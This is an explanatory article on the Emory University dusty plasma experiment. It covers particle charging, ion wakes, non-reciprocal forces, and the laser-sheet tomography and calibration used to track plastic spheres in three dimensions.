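# The three-dimensional particle tracking experiment behind Emory's dusty plasma findings

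## Dusty plasma and the Emory study

A dusty plasma is an ionized gas containing small, electrically charged solid particles. Such plasmas occur in Saturn's rings, in comet tails and in the reactors used to make computer chips. Physicists also produce them on purpose because the particles, unlike the surrounding electrons and ions, are large enough to film individually.

In 2025 four physicists at Emory University in Atlanta used recordings of this kind to work out the forces between the particles. *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained a neural network, a machine-learning model that can approximate a wide range of functions, on the motion of 9 to 18 plastic particles floating in argon plasma. The learned forces account for more than 99% of the variance in the measured accelerations and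 conflict with some common assumptions about how dust becomes charged. These findings depend on recordings from a laser and camera system that follows each particle in three dimensions.

### How dust becomes charged

A plasma is a gas in which some atoms have lost an electron, leaving free electrons and positive ions that allow the gas to conduct electricity. The laboratory plasmas in this field are weakly ionized, meaning most atoms stay neutral. An oscillating voltage on a metal electrode sustains the ionization.

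A grain of dust in such a gas collects the particles that hit it, which at first are mostly electrons. Electrons are far lighter and much hotter than ions. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, a preprint of the 2025 paper, give an electron temperature of 1 to 2 electronvolts (roughly 12,000 to 23,000 kelvin) and an ion temperature of 0.04 electronvolts, not far above room temperature. At those temperatures, a typical electron moves more than a thousand times faster than a typical argon ion. The grain therefore becomes negatively charged, then repels most approaching electrons and attracts ions until the two currents cancel and its charge settles. Merlino (2021), in *Dusty plasmas*, compares the grain to a spacecraft in the Earth's shadow, which charges in the same way.

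The standard theory of this process is the orbital-motion-limited theory. It treats the grain as a small conducting sphere, which gives a charge of

q = 4πε₀aV

where a is the grain's radius, V its voltage relative to the surrounding plasma and ε₀ a constant of nature. In a given plasma V should be the same for every grain, so the charge should grow in proportion to the radius. Merlino puts the charge on a grain one micrometre across at about 2,000 electrons. Scaling that up in proportion gives about 20,000 for a particle ten micrometres across, which falls inside the range of 10,000 to 50,000 that Yu and Burton (2023), in *3D tracking of particles in a dusty plasma by laser sheet tomography*, give for particles of about that size.

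The agreement is only rough, and a real experiment may not meet the theory's assumptions, which are that electrons and ions reach the grain without colliding with anything, that other grains are too far away to matter, and that the plasma is uniform. The particles in the Emory experiments float where the plasma is far from uniform.

### What holds a particle up

That place is the plasma sheath, the thin layer above an electrode where a strong vertical electric field holds the particles up. The electrode is negative, so the field drives positive ions down towards it and pushes negative particles up. A particle floats where the upward push equals its weight, qE = mg, where E is the field strength.

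*Introduction to the physics of dusty plasmas* (Thomas, 2021) gives a typical example in which a grain 3 micrometres across with 4,600 surplus electrons needs a field of 3.8 volts per centimetre to support its weight. The largest Emory particles weigh about sixty times as much. If one of them carries 50,000 surplus electrons, the top of Yu and Burton's range, it needs about 20 volts per centimetre (calculated from their figures, not reported by them).

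The field grows stronger towards the electrode, which makes the balance stable. A particle that sinks a little meets a stronger upward push and rises again, so it bobs up and down as if on a spring. A sideways field keeps it from drifting off the edge. Yu and Burton estimate that the vertical forces are 10 to 100 times larger than the horizontal ones.

Heavier particles float lower. Weight grows with the cube of the radius while charge, in the simple theory, grows only with the radius, so a larger particle sinks to where the electric field is strong enough to balance its weight. No manufacturer can make the particles exactly alike, so even a batch sold as identical spreads out over slightly different heights. Researchers can therefore use a particle's average height to learn something about its mass.

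### Screening

Two negative particles repel each other, but in a plasma they do so more weakly than they would in empty space. Each particle pushes electrons away and attracts ions, so a cloud with a slight excess of positive charge forms around it. Seen from far enough away, the cloud cancels the particle's charge. The screening length, usually written λ, is the distance over which the plasma weakens the electric force between two particles. The usual formula for the force at a separation r is

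F = (q₁q₂ / 4πε₀r²) × (1 + r/λ) × e^(−r/λ)

The first bracket is the ordinary electric repulsion between two charges, and the rest is the reduction caused by the plasma. The force is 74% of its value in empty space at one screening length, 20% at three, and 4% at five.

Merlino gives 50 to 500 micrometres as the typical screening length in laboratory dusty plasmas. In the sheath, however, ions stream towards the electrode faster than the speed of sound in the plasma and have little time to gather around a particle, so electrons do most of the screening. Yu and colleagues put the screening length due to electrons alone at 1 to 2 millimetres in their experiments.

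The formula is also symmetrical. Exchanging the two particles doesn't change the force, as expected from Newton's third law, but this symmetry fails in the sheath.

### Ion wakes and non-reciprocal forces

The streaming ions cause this. As they pass a negative particle, its charge bends their paths inwards, and they bunch together a short distance below it. This creates a region of extra positive charge called an ion wake, which theorists often model as a single positive charge beneath the particle.

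When one particle floats somewhat higher than its neighbour and off to one side, its wake hangs down near the lower particle and attracts it. The lower particle's wake is further down, too far from the upper particle to offset much of the repulsion between the two negative charges. So the wake draws the lower particle in, while the upper particle moves away. Forces between two particles that are not equal and opposite are called non-reciprocal.

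The size of the effect depends on the difference in height between the particles. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with two nearly identical particles from their 15-particle experiment. When both were at the same height, the forces were equal and opposite. When one was 0.15 millimetres above the other, they still repelled each other, but at the closest separation the horizontal push on the upper particle was about twice the push on the lower one. At a height difference of 0.30 millimetres, the push on the lower particle became a pull.

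Ilya Nemenman, one of the paper's two senior authors, says more simply in Emory University's press release for the study, *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma*, that "a leading particle attracts the trailing particle", while the trailing one always repels the leader. The leading particle is the upper one, which the ions reach first. The release compares the particles to two boats on a lake, each disturbed by the other's wake. Judging by the example above, the leading particle attracts the trailing one only when the height difference is large enough.

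Newton's third law still holds for the particles and their environment taken together, as Ivlev, Bartnick and colleagues (2014) point out in *Statistical mechanics for non-reciprocal forces*. The ions carry off the momentum that seems to vanish when only the particles are counted.

Ivlev and colleagues also quantify the imbalance by writing the force on one particle as (1 − Δ) times a reciprocal force and the force on its partner as (1 + Δ) times the same force. If Δ is zero, the forces balance. The two-to-one ratio in the Emory example corresponds to a Δ of one third (again calculated from the published ratio). When Δ exceeds 1, the two forces point in the same direction, as happens when the lower particle chases an upper one that is moving away. Such a pair can take energy from the flowing ions and propel itself. *Emerging activity in bilayered dispersions with wake-mediated interactions*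 (2015) describes how pairs of particles pass continuously from an inactive, stacked state into an active one as the forces between them change.

Physicists knew about wakes long before the Emory work. The review *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) cites papers on wake-mediated forces in dusty plasmas going back to 1999. But physicists lacked a precise account of how the force varies with separation, height and particle size.

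### Why the forces must come from the motion

No instrument can be mounted on a particle ten micrometres wide to measure the force its neighbour exerts. Physicists measure the density and temperature of plasmas with small electrodes called Langmuir probes, but the conference abstract *Using machine learning to turn particles into probes in dusty plasmas* notes that these are millimetres in size and intrusive. A probe about a hundred times wider than the particles would disturb the forces it was supposed to measure. Theory cannot yet substitute for measurement. In March 2026, the preprint *DustNET* described fully predictive models of dusty plasmas as elusive.

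That leaves the particles themselves. By Newton's second law a particle's acceleration equals the total force on it divided by its mass, a quantity known as the reduced force. Anyone who can record where a particle goes can work out how it accelerates, and so what reduced force acts on it. The difficulty is that the acceleration reveals only a total. Yu and colleagues write the horizontal acceleration as a sum of three parts:

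acceleration = forces from the other particles + force from the surroundings − drag from the gas

Researchers have to observe the particles in many different arrangements to separate these forces. The force from a neighbour changes with the distance between the two particles, the force from the surroundings changes with position, and the drag changes with speed. Particles that hardly move provide little of this variation.

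Earlier work, including the group's own, had this limitation. Yu, Cho and Burton (2022), in *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas*, inferred forces from one or two particles jiggling around their resting positions. This approach gives the force near a single separation but little information about other distances. It also cannot separate the effects of size and height, because heavy particles rest lower in the sheath, where the plasma is different. If a heavy particle at rest has an unexpected charge, either its size or its position could be responsible. Particles in vigorous motion pass through the same heights at different times, so researchers can compare large and small ones under the same conditions.

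The data also have to be three-dimensional, even though the Emory team inferred only horizontal forces. A camera looking straight down records only horizontal distances, and two particles half a millimetre apart in that view may push or pull on each other depending on which is higher and by how much. Two-dimensional data would combine these cases into an average that describes none of them. The team did not infer vertical forces because those that confine the particles are about a hundred times stronger than the others, and it judged that separating out the weaker vertical ones would need finer time resolution.

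Yu and Burton use two particles from a cloud of fifteen to show how much a two-dimensional view hides. Seen from above, one particle ranges widely while the other stays near the centre. The reason is visible in three dimensions, where the particle near the centre, which is heavier, floats about half a millimetre lower.

Finally, the experimenter has to tell the particles apart, partly because their masses differ. In one pair that Yu and colleagues examined, the heavier particle had 2.6 times the mass of the lighter, so equal forces gave them very different accelerations. Treating all particles as identical would make this look like a difference in force. The team did not know the masses in advance, so they used each particle's average height, its size identifier, as a stand-in. The experimenter also has to follow each particle over time, because acceleration is calculated from a single particle's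 path. If the software confuses two particles as they pass, it records a sudden jump that no force caused. Particle image velocimetry, a common technique that maps the average velocity of groups of particles, avoids this error but does not provide the individual paths needed to infer forces.

### The people and the dates

Wentao Yu and Justin Burton carried out the experiments. Burton is an experimental physicist who runs the laboratory, and Yu was then his doctoral student. Yu's 2024 dissertation, *Inferring force laws from many-body systems in dusty plasma by machine learning*, describes building the three-dimensional tracking system first and then moving on to the forces. Yu and Burton developed the learning method with their two coauthors, Nemenman, a theoretical physicist, and Eslam Abdelaleem, then also a graduate student. Yu wrote the code and Abdelaleem reviewed it. According to Emory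 University, the four met weekly for more than a year to settle on the structure of the network.

The tracking predates the headlines by several years. A conference abstract from March 2020, *Dynamical Inference of Forces Using Three-dimensional Tomographic Imaging of Dusty Plasmas*, reported tracking up to 50 particles for tens of seconds. Yu and Burton published their full account of the method in *Physics of Plasmas* in 2023.

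Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues posted the first preprint of the force study on October 8, 2023. They revised it in September 2024 and again in April 2025, and by then it had the final paper's title. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper on July 31, 2025, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Reveals Hidden Physics in Cosmic Dust*. A library record lists August 5, which is probably the date of the printed issue.

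News outlets reported the study widely again in April 2026, but those reports describe results from summer 2025 and repeat the university's release from that year.

On March 10, 2026, the National Academy of Sciences (2026) announced that the paper had won a Cozzarelli Prize, which goes each year to six PNAS papers, chosen this time from more than 3,600. Some accounts date the prize to May, when the university published its own story, *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (Emory University, 2026). Clark (2026) reports in *Emory scientists selected for U.S. Genesis Mission awards* that the US Department of Energy chose Burton and Nemenman in July to lead a follow-up project. They want to extend the approach from a laboratory system of 2,000 particles to plasmas in space, and Nemenman hopes to find an equivalent of the ideal gas law for systems of that complexity.

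## Preparing the plasma and the particles

The Emory experiment takes place in a vacuum chamber, above an aluminium disc electrode 15 centimetres across. The experimenters pump out the air, let in argon at about 1 pascal (a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure) and apply a radio-frequency voltage to the disc to create a plasma. They shake a small reservoir so that plastic spheres fall into the plasma, where they become negatively charged and float a few millimetres above the disc. A magnet inside the disc keeps the spheres circulating.

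Yu and colleagues single out the magnet as unusual. The rest resembles the laboratory's earlier equipment, but the pressure, the mix of sphere sizes and the number of spheres all affect how much researchers can learn about forces from the recordings.

### Argon, pressure and power

Argon is chemically inert, so it doesn't react with the plastic or the metal. Keeping its pressure low reduces the drag on the spheres. At 1 pascal an argon atom travels about 5 millimetres between collisions, hundreds of times the width of a sphere, and under those conditions the drag follows a simple rule, Epstein's law. A moving sphere slows at a rate of γ times its speed. For these spheres in argon,

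γ = 12.2 P / d

where P is the pressure in pascals, d the diameter in micrometres and γ a rate per second. At 1 pascal γ is about 0.95 for the largest spheres and 1.5 for the smallest. A large sphere with nothing else pushing it would lose almost two-thirds of its speed in a second. At ten times the pressure it would do so in a tenth of a second, and the particles would hardly move.

The pressure can also be too low. *The origin of large amplitude oscillations of dust particles in a plasma* (2019), from the same laboratory, reports that below a threshold pressure, typically 1 pascal, a particle can begin to bounce up and down on its own, sometimes by more than a centimetre. The researchers used a Langmuir probe but found no slow fluctuations in the plasma that could drive the bouncing, and their simulations suggested that random disturbances were too weak to cause it.

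Yu describes a likelier cause, delayed charging. The charge a particle settles at depends on its height, but the particle takes a little time to gain or lose electrons, so its charge lags behind its position during a bounce. The electric force at a given height then differs slightly between the way up and the way down, and the particle gains energy in each cycle. The five force-law runs used pressures of 0.75 to 1.20 pascals, close to the threshold, but the particles' vertical movements stayed small.

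The voltage on the disc oscillates at 13.56 megahertz, a standard frequency for industrial and scientific equipment. At the densities the team measured, 2 to 6 × 10¹³ electrons per cubic metre, electrons can follow a voltage that oscillates at up to roughly 40 to 70 megahertz. Argon ions, which are about 73,000 times heavier, can follow one only up to roughly 0.2 megahertz (both limits are calculated from those densities), so they respond only to the average voltage. Because the electrons are also much hotter than the ions, the disc acquires a steady negative voltage, which was 5 to 15 volts in these experiments. This voltage maintains the sheath that holds the particles up.

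The team used 2 to 7 watts of power, which ionizes about one argon atom in several million (calculated from the densities). More power would make the plasma denser and shorten the screening length, so the particles would affect each other over smaller distances.

The disc is much wider than the region the particles occupy, so the sheath above its centre is almost flat and the electric field there is almost vertical. An aluminium ring 3.7 millimetres high around the disc's edge gently confines the particles sideways. In experiments with single particles, Yu found that the stiffness of this horizontal trap could differ from its average by up to 20% depending on direction, even though the apparatus was quite symmetrical. The laser could account for only about 1%, and Yu suspected background flows in the plasma. So the team could not safely assume a shape for the trap, and had to learn the force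 from the surroundings along with the forces between particles.

### The spheres and their sizes

The spheres are made of melamine-formaldehyde, a hard plastic resin, and come from the German company microParticles. The team used three sizes:

| Diameter (µm) | Mass (ng) |
|---|---|
| 8.00 ± 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 9.46 ± 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 12.8 ± 0.32 | 1.65 |

Because the particles are regular spheres of known density (1,510 kilograms per cubic metre), researchers can calculate their mass from their diameter. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so a 2.5% tolerance in the diameter of the largest spheres becomes about 7% in mass. When the laboratory measured its own 9.46-micrometre spheres, they appeared 2 to 3% larger than they were. *The origin of large amplitude oscillations of dust particles in a plasma* attributes this to blurring at the edges of the images. Masses calculated from those measurements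 would have been 6 to 9% too high.

Experimenters usually try to make their particles as alike as possible, but the Emory team mixed sizes, partly to find out how charge depends on mass. A wide range of masses makes it easier to tell whether charge grows with the cube root of mass, as the standard theory predicts, or, say, in direct proportion to it. Among the largest spheres alone, a 7% difference in mass would mean a charge difference of 2% under the cube-root relationship and 7% under direct proportionality, and measurement error could easily hide such small differences. From the smallest spheres to the largest, mass increases about fourfold, so charge would increase by a factor of 1.6 under the first relationship and 4.1 under the second (calculated from the masses above). Spheres of different sizes also float at different heights, and ion wakes then make the forces between them non-reciprocal.

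The charges of different particles can be compared fairly only at the same height, because conditions in the sheath change quickly with height. In the 15-particle run, the force between two similar particles more than doubled when both moved down by 0.2 millimetres. The small and large particles that Yu and colleagues single out in that run had average heights about 0.4 millimetres apart, while a typical particle's height had a standard deviation of only 0.12 millimetres. The two groups therefore overlapped mainly at the extremes of their vertical motion. The team compared their charges at a height roughly halfway between them, so this comparison depends on data from a fairly narrow range of heights.

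The labelled sizes also serve as a reference for mass. The team could not determine the masses from the forces between particles alone, because dividing every mass by four and every charge by two would leave the accelerations unchanged. They therefore set the mass scale by requiring the particles identified as 12.8 micrometres wide to have an average mass of 1.65 nanograms, the manufacturer's figure.

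### Balancing a sphere against gravity

The same mass gives a rough idea of the electric field in the sheath. A 12.8-micrometre sphere has a weight of

mg = (1.65 × 10⁻¹² kg) × (9.8 m/s²) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ N

Yu and colleagues put the charge on their particles at about 10⁴ electrons, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ coulombs. The field needed to support the sphere is therefore

E = mg / q ≈ 10⁴ V/m

or about 100 volts per centimetre. This is five times the field calculated earlier for a sphere with 50,000 electrons.

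A field of 10⁴ volts per metre is hard to reconcile with the voltage on the disc. The particles floated about 4.2 millimetres above the disc, and a constant field of that strength would require a difference of 42 volts over that distance. The true difference would be larger, because the field strengthens towards the disc. Yet the disc's steady voltage was only 5 to 15 volts below zero. The plasma's positive voltage adds to the difference, but the largest spheres probably also carry more than 10⁴ electrons. For an earlier experiment with spheres of this size, Yu used the standard charging theory to calculate a charge of 22,500 to 26,000 electrons. With that charge, a field of about 4,000 volts per metre would be enough to hold them up. These field and voltage estimates are calculated from the published figures.

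The published particle heights differ. The September 2024 preprint gave about 5 millimetres for the force-law runs, and the April 2025 version changed this to 4.2 millimetres. Yu and Burton give 1 to 2 centimetres for their tracking experiments. At least part of the difference is probably real, because their experiments included pressures as low as 0.1 pascal, and the sheath expands as the pressure falls, which lifts the particles.

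A more negative disc also produces a thicker sheath. In the one- and two-particle experiments, the disc was at about −36 volts. Child's law, a textbook estimate, gives a sheath about 12 millimetres thick at that voltage and 5 millimetres at −10 volts. The estimate assumes 4 × 10¹³ electrons per cubic metre at 1.5 electronvolts and ignores the plasma's own voltage, but the results are close to the reported heights.

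### Why the particles have to keep moving

Without a source of energy, drag would bring the particles to rest in a regular pattern, with every pair at a fixed distance. The team needed a range of distances, and fitted its force law over separations of 0.3 to 1.2 millimetres. For one pair with a fitted screening length of 0.42 millimetres, the usual formula implies that the force falls by a factor of about 60 over that range. A pair at rest would provide only one point on this curve, which many combinations of charge and screening length could fit.

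Small vibrations provide a little more information, because they also reveal the slope of the curve at that point. Yu shows why this is often not enough. For two identical particles that rest a distance r₀ apart, the usual formula gives a screening length of

λ = (r₀/2) × [√((ωₚ² + ω₋²) / (ωₚ² − ω₋²)) − 1]

Here ω₋² is the stiffness of the horizontal trap in its weaker direction, along which the pair lines up, and ωₚ² is the stiffness of the repulsion between the particles. When the two are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so a small error in their ratio has a large effect on the screening length. If ωₚ² is 1.10 times ω₋², the screening length is 1.8 times r₀. If it is 1.05 times ω₋², the screening length is 2.7 times r₀, which is 50% longer.

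This method also assumes the formula is correct, whereas the team wanted to learn the shape of the force from the data. A neural network can fit almost any curve, but the data don't constrain it at separations the particles never reach. Pairs that repeatedly approach each other and move apart provide data over the whole range.

### How the magnet drives the motion

Researchers in the laboratory had already observed vigorous motion without a magnet. Yu and Burton filmed 11 particles at 0.1 pascal, where spontaneous bouncing supplied the energy and the particles moved about 1 millimetre vertically and 10 millimetres horizontally. In earlier experiments at 0.71 pascals, Yu reports, a single layer of particles kept switching between a crystal and a gas-like state. The crystalline periods would have been little use for learning forces.

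The magnet provides a steadier source of energy. It is a neodymium cylinder 7.5 centimetres across, set in a cavity machined into the disc. Its field at the height of the particles is about 0.04 tesla, several hundred times the Earth's.

A magnetic field pushes a moving ion at right angles to both the field and the ion's motion. The ions above the disc stream downwards but also have some sideways velocity, and the magnet's field varies from place to place, so the ions swirl around the centre as they fall. The deflection is modest because an argon ion entering the sheath at about 2 kilometres per second would follow a curve with a radius of around 2 centimetres, several times the distance it has left to fall (calculated for an electron temperature of 1.5 electronvolts).

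The swirling ions transfer momentum to the particles by striking them or passing close by. This push, called ion drag, acts in the same rotational direction on every particle, so the whole group circulates. In the magnet experiment that Yu and Burton describe, a full turn took about half a second. The magnet has almost no direct effect on the spheres. For a large sphere carrying 10⁴ electrons, the calculated magnetic force is about 25,000 times weaker than the drag from the gas.

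Ion drag can sustain the motion because it adds energy on every turn. A particle rolling around in an ordinary bowl gains nothing by returning to its starting point, but a force that always points forwards along a circular path does work the whole way round. In their computer simulation of the experiment, Yu and colleagues represent this force, per unit of mass, as

fₓ = Ω²y,  f_y = −Ω²x

where x and y are measured from the centre and Ω sets the strength. A particle gains 2πr²Ω² of energy per unit of mass on each clockwise circuit of radius r. For a group turning as a whole, this gain balances the loss to gas drag at an angular speed of Ω²/γ. The simulation used Ω = 4.25 per second. Combined with the drag on a 10-micrometre sphere at 1 pascal, this gives a turn of about 0.4 seconds, close to the observed half second. (The turning time is calculated here, and the pressure is an assumption.)

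With the magnet, Yu and Burton measured movements of about 3 millimetres horizontally and 0.2 millimetres vertically, much less than in the bouncing experiment. The smaller movements help because the particles stay in a thin layer that a laser can scan quickly, and they come close to each other more often. In the force-law runs, the particles moved through a region of roughly 10 × 10 × 1 millimetres.

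The lighter particles ranged further than the heavy ones, usually vertically as well as horizontally, so their recorded positions span a wider range.

The magnet may also change the forces under study. In a field of 0.04 tesla, a typical electron moves in circles of about 0.1 millimetres (calculated for the same electron temperature), which is smaller than the distances between particles. Electrons do most of the screening in the sheath, and Yu suggests that weak magnetic fields may contribute to the unexpected link between particle size and screening length. Comparable runs without the magnet would help settle this, but the particles might not move enough to provide the data.

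### Too few particles

Yu and colleagues found that systems with fewer than about nine particles tended to form a rotating crystal. The ions still pushed the particles, but the particles turned together like points on a wheel, so the distances between them hardly changed. A recording of this motion can contain almost no information about how the force depends on distance.

The team reports the minimum of nine as an observation and does not derive it from theory, so it may differ at other pressures or with other mixtures of particle sizes.

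### Contamination and drift

In the single-particle experiments, Yu at first disturbed a floating sphere by moving a grounded metal rod close to it, but this sometimes deposited extra particles in the experiment. Holding a small magnet outside the chamber and then quickly removing it gave nearly identical results without the contamination.

In some experiments a particle's random jiggling grew stronger over time, as if the particle were heating up. Yu suspected contamination by dust too fine for the camera to detect but could not confirm it. The remedy was often to switch off the plasma, let the particle fall and start again with a new one. Invisible dust would be a more serious problem in a force-law run, because the model includes only the visible particles, so the dust's effects would be attributed to something else.

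Conditions also drift. Yu saw this in nearly all the one- and two-particle experiments, most clearly in the position around which a particle moved. The shift was less than one camera pixel, or about 50 micrometres, but the particles were moving only about that far. The same sideways shift would matter much less in the force-law runs, where particles travel millimetres. A slow change in the plasma could still alter the charges and forces during a recording, so the team checked that a model trained on parts of a recording also worked on the rest.

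### The five runs

Yu and colleagues learned their force laws from five recordings. Each spread below is the standard deviation of a particle's position, averaged over all particles in the run.

| Particles | Pressure (Pa) | Vertical spread (mm) | Horizontal spread (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.082 | 1.14 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 2.24 |
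| 18 | 1.20 | 0.033 | 1.38 |

The cloud of particles is flat, with a horizontal spread 12 to 42 times its vertical spread. The particles' vertical motion is small but fast, at 4 to 25 oscillations per second in the tracking experiments, so the laser has to scan much faster than that to follow it.

The run at the lowest pressure has the largest spread in both directions, and the run at the highest pressure has the smallest vertical spread. Weaker drag at low pressure would help to explain this, but the runs also differed in the number of particles, the plasma conditions and the mixture of particle sizes. For example, the 15-particle run included five 8.00-micrometre spheres, and the 18-particle run included five 9.46-micrometre spheres.

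Yu and Burton also describe a 15-particle recording made with the magnet, but they give its pressure as 1.0 pascal, so it may not be the 15-particle run in the table.

Three of the five runs used the same pressure, so the set covers only three pressures. The team later reported that the relationship between charge and mass changes steadily with pressure, but Yu acknowledges that establishing that relationship will take more data.

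## Scanning the laser sheet and calibrating its height

The Emory team finds the particles' heights by lighting one thin horizontal layer at a time. A tilting mirror sweeps a sheet of laser light up through the particles, 200 times a second in the force-law runs, while a high-speed camera films from above. A particle scatters light only while the sheet is crossing it, so the moment it lights up gives its height. This method, called laser-sheet tomography, needs only one camera, whereas stereoscopic methods need at least two.

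The sweep must finish before the particles move far, and the team must know the sheet's height at every moment.

### From the laser to the camera

The light comes from a 2.5-watt diode laser, which is at least 500 times as powerful as an ordinary laser pointer. The beam strikes a mirror 500 millimetres from the centre of the particles. The mirror sits on a galvo motor, which turns back and forth through small angles set by a voltage. A cylindrical lens then spreads the beam sideways into a horizontal sheet, and a plano-convex lens focuses the sheet vertically so that it is thin where it crosses the particles.

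Yu and Burton measured the sheet's brightness at that point and found that it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.13 millimetres. About 95% of the light therefore falls in a layer half a millimetre thick, roughly 40 times the width of the largest spheres.

The camera, a Phantom v711, looks down from 525 millimetres above the particles. In the single- and two-particle experiments of 2022, each pixel covered 0.051 millimetres.

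The mirror only has to turn 0.23 degrees to raise the sheet by 4 millimetres at a distance of 500 millimetres (calculated from the distance), because a reflected beam turns through twice the angle of the mirror. The sheet slants slightly because it fans out from the mirror, and the team corrects for this after tracking.

A function generator, an instrument that produces repeating voltages, drives the motor with a sawtooth wave. The voltage rises steadily and then drops sharply, so the sheet moves up through the particles at a constant speed and returns quickly to the bottom.

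### How a slice gives a height

One full sweep is a scan, and each camera image within it is a slice. If the sheet rises a distance s in each cycle of the mirror and the camera takes n images per cycle, then

height of slice k = height of slice 0 + k × (s / n)

In the 2022 experiments, described in *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas*, n was 20 and the slices were 0.2 millimetres apart, so s was 4 millimetres. A particle brightest in slice 12 is 0.8 millimetres higher than one brightest in slice 8.

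The formula works only if the camera and the mirror stay in step, so in those experiments the team synchronized the camera's clock with the function generator. The 15-particle force-law run lasted 49.4 seconds and, at the settings given below, produced about 395,000 images. If the two clocks had differed by even one part in 100,000, the count would have been off by four images by the end, and every particle would have seemed to drift vertically by 0.4 millimetres (calculated here), which is as large as the difference in average height between the small and large particles in that run.

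### Scan rate and camera rate

The camera has to take all the slices of one scan before the next begins, so

images per second = slices per scan × scans per second

The group has published these settings:

| Experiment | Scans per second | Images per second | Slices per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One and two particles (2022) | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 11 particles, no magnet (2023) | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
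| 15 particles, with magnet (2023) | 200 | 4,000 | 20 |
| Five force-law runs (2025) | 200 | 8,000 | 40 |

For the force-law runs, Yu and colleagues kept the scan rate of the earlier magnet experiment but doubled the camera rate. Each sweep covered about 4 millimetres, so the slices were 0.1 millimetres apart.

Each scan gives one three-dimensional position per particle. At 200 scans per second, a particle that bobs up and down 25 times a second gets

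200 / 25 = 8 positions per cycle

and a particle that circles the centre in half a second gets

200 × 0.5 = 100 positions per turn

Scanning 50 times per second would give only two positions per vertical cycle. If both fell at the midpoint of the motion, the particle would seem not to move. The slower rate was adequate for the 11-particle experiment because those particles bobbed about four times a second, which gave roughly 13 positions per cycle.

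Eight positions per cycle trace the vertical motion fairly well, though in the worst case two of them fall on either side of a peak and miss its height by 8% of the amplitude. Accelerations are harder to recover. The simplest estimate uses three successive positions, and it is 5% too small for a smooth oscillation sampled eight times per cycle. For the circling motion, with 100 positions per turn, the error is only 0.03% (both errors are calculated here).

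An error of 5% would ruin any attempt to measure the vertical forces between particles, because the confining forces are about 100 times stronger and the error alone would be about five times as large as the forces of interest. The team's learning method has the same problem. It compares forces and accelerations over a window of 16 time steps, or 0.08 seconds, which is long enough for two complete vertical oscillations but only about a sixth of a turn around the centre. Yu and colleagues therefore used the heights only as an input to the model.

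The sheet also has to move much faster than the particles. Covering 4 millimetres in a two-hundredth of a second requires a speed of 800 millimetres per second. That is 30 times the vertical speed reached by a typical particle in the 15-particle run, which was about 27 millimetres per second (calculated from the particle's frequency and the spread of its heights). *A single-camera, 3D scanning velocimetry system for quantifying active particle aggregations* (2021) describes a similar apparatus for filming groups of swimming animals, and its sheet also moved 30 times faster than the animals. At this ratio, a particle moving in the same direction as the sheet stays lit about 3% longer than one at rest.

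The particles in a scan are still not all photographed at the same moment. If one is 1 millimetre above another, the sheet reaches it 1.25 milliseconds later. In that time, a particle circling 3 millimetres from the centre moves about 0.05 millimetres, or one pixel. The team later corrects for this by interpolating all the positions to a common time.

### Why a particle should appear in several slices

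The laser sheet is thicker than the gap between slices, so each particle appears in several neighbouring images. Its relative brightness in these images shows where it lies between slices, so its height can be measured more finely than the slice spacing.

The table shows how the light from one particle would be divided among the slices if the particle were level with the middle of one of them. The shares are calculated from the measured thickness of the sheet, assuming that the shutter stays open for the whole interval between images.

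| Slice spacing (mm) | Brightest slice | Each neighbour | Each slice beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 56% | 21% | 1% |
| 0.47 | 93% | 4% | 0% |

Now suppose that the slices are 0.2 millimetres apart and the particle is 0.05 millimetres above the middle of one. That slice receives 53% of the light, the one below 12%, the one above 32%, and the next one up 3%. Averaging the heights of the slices, with each weighted by its share of the light, gives

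(−0.2 × 0.12) + (0 × 0.53) + (0.2 × 0.32) + (0.4 × 0.03) ≈ 0.05 mm

which is the particle's true position. The tracking software calculates the same kind of brightness-weighted average.

The last row of the table corresponds to a sweep of about 9.3 millimetres divided into 20 slices. Almost all the light then falls in a single image, so averaging across images does little to refine the height. A taller sweep covers a greater range of heights, but each height measurement becomes less precise unless the camera also takes more images per scan. The force-law runs needed only a short sweep because the particles formed a thin layer.

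### Calibrating the height

The team measured the distance s with two pieces of stiff paper because the function generator's settings are not enough to determine it. The distance also depends on how far the motor turns for a given voltage and on whether the mirror follows the sawtooth accurately.

One was an isosceles right triangle, placed upright at the centre of the electrode, where the particles would later float. The sheet of light made a bright horizontal line across it. The triangle narrows towards its tip, so the line's length depended on the sheet's height. If the triangle stands on its longest side, for example, the line gets 2 millimetres shorter for every millimetre that the sheet rises. The camera looks straight down, so it can measure the line's length but not its height directly.

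The length in the image is slightly misleading, because objects look larger when they are closer to the camera. A line 4 millimetres higher appears about 0.8% longer (calculated from the camera's distance). The second piece of paper, a rectangle 4 millimetres behind the triangle, solved this problem. The light that missed the triangle drew another line on the rectangle, and the true length of this line was the same at every height. It served as a ruler that moved up and down with the sheet:

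true length on triangle = true length on rectangle × (pixels on triangle / pixels on rectangle)

The known angles of the triangle then gave the height of the sheet.

During the calibration, Yu and Burton ran the camera at 19.95 times the scan frequency. At exactly 20 times, the camera would have caught the sheet at the same 20 heights in every cycle, and further cycles would have added nothing. At 19.95 times, each successive group of 20 images falls slightly later in the cycle, by 1/399 of its length. After 20 cycles the camera has taken

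19.95 × 20 = 399 images

each at a different point in the cycle. Rearranged in order, they show a single cycle in fine detail. A strobe light slightly out of step with a spinning wheel makes it appear to turn slowly in much the same way.

At 200 mirror scans per second, the whole measurement takes a tenth of a second. For a sweep of 9.3 millimetres, neighbouring points are 0.023 millimetres apart, compared with 0.47 millimetres for 20 images (calculated here). The technique assumes that every cycle is the same. It also cannot detect a slow change in the mirror's motion during a later recording, because the triangle occupies the space that the particles need.

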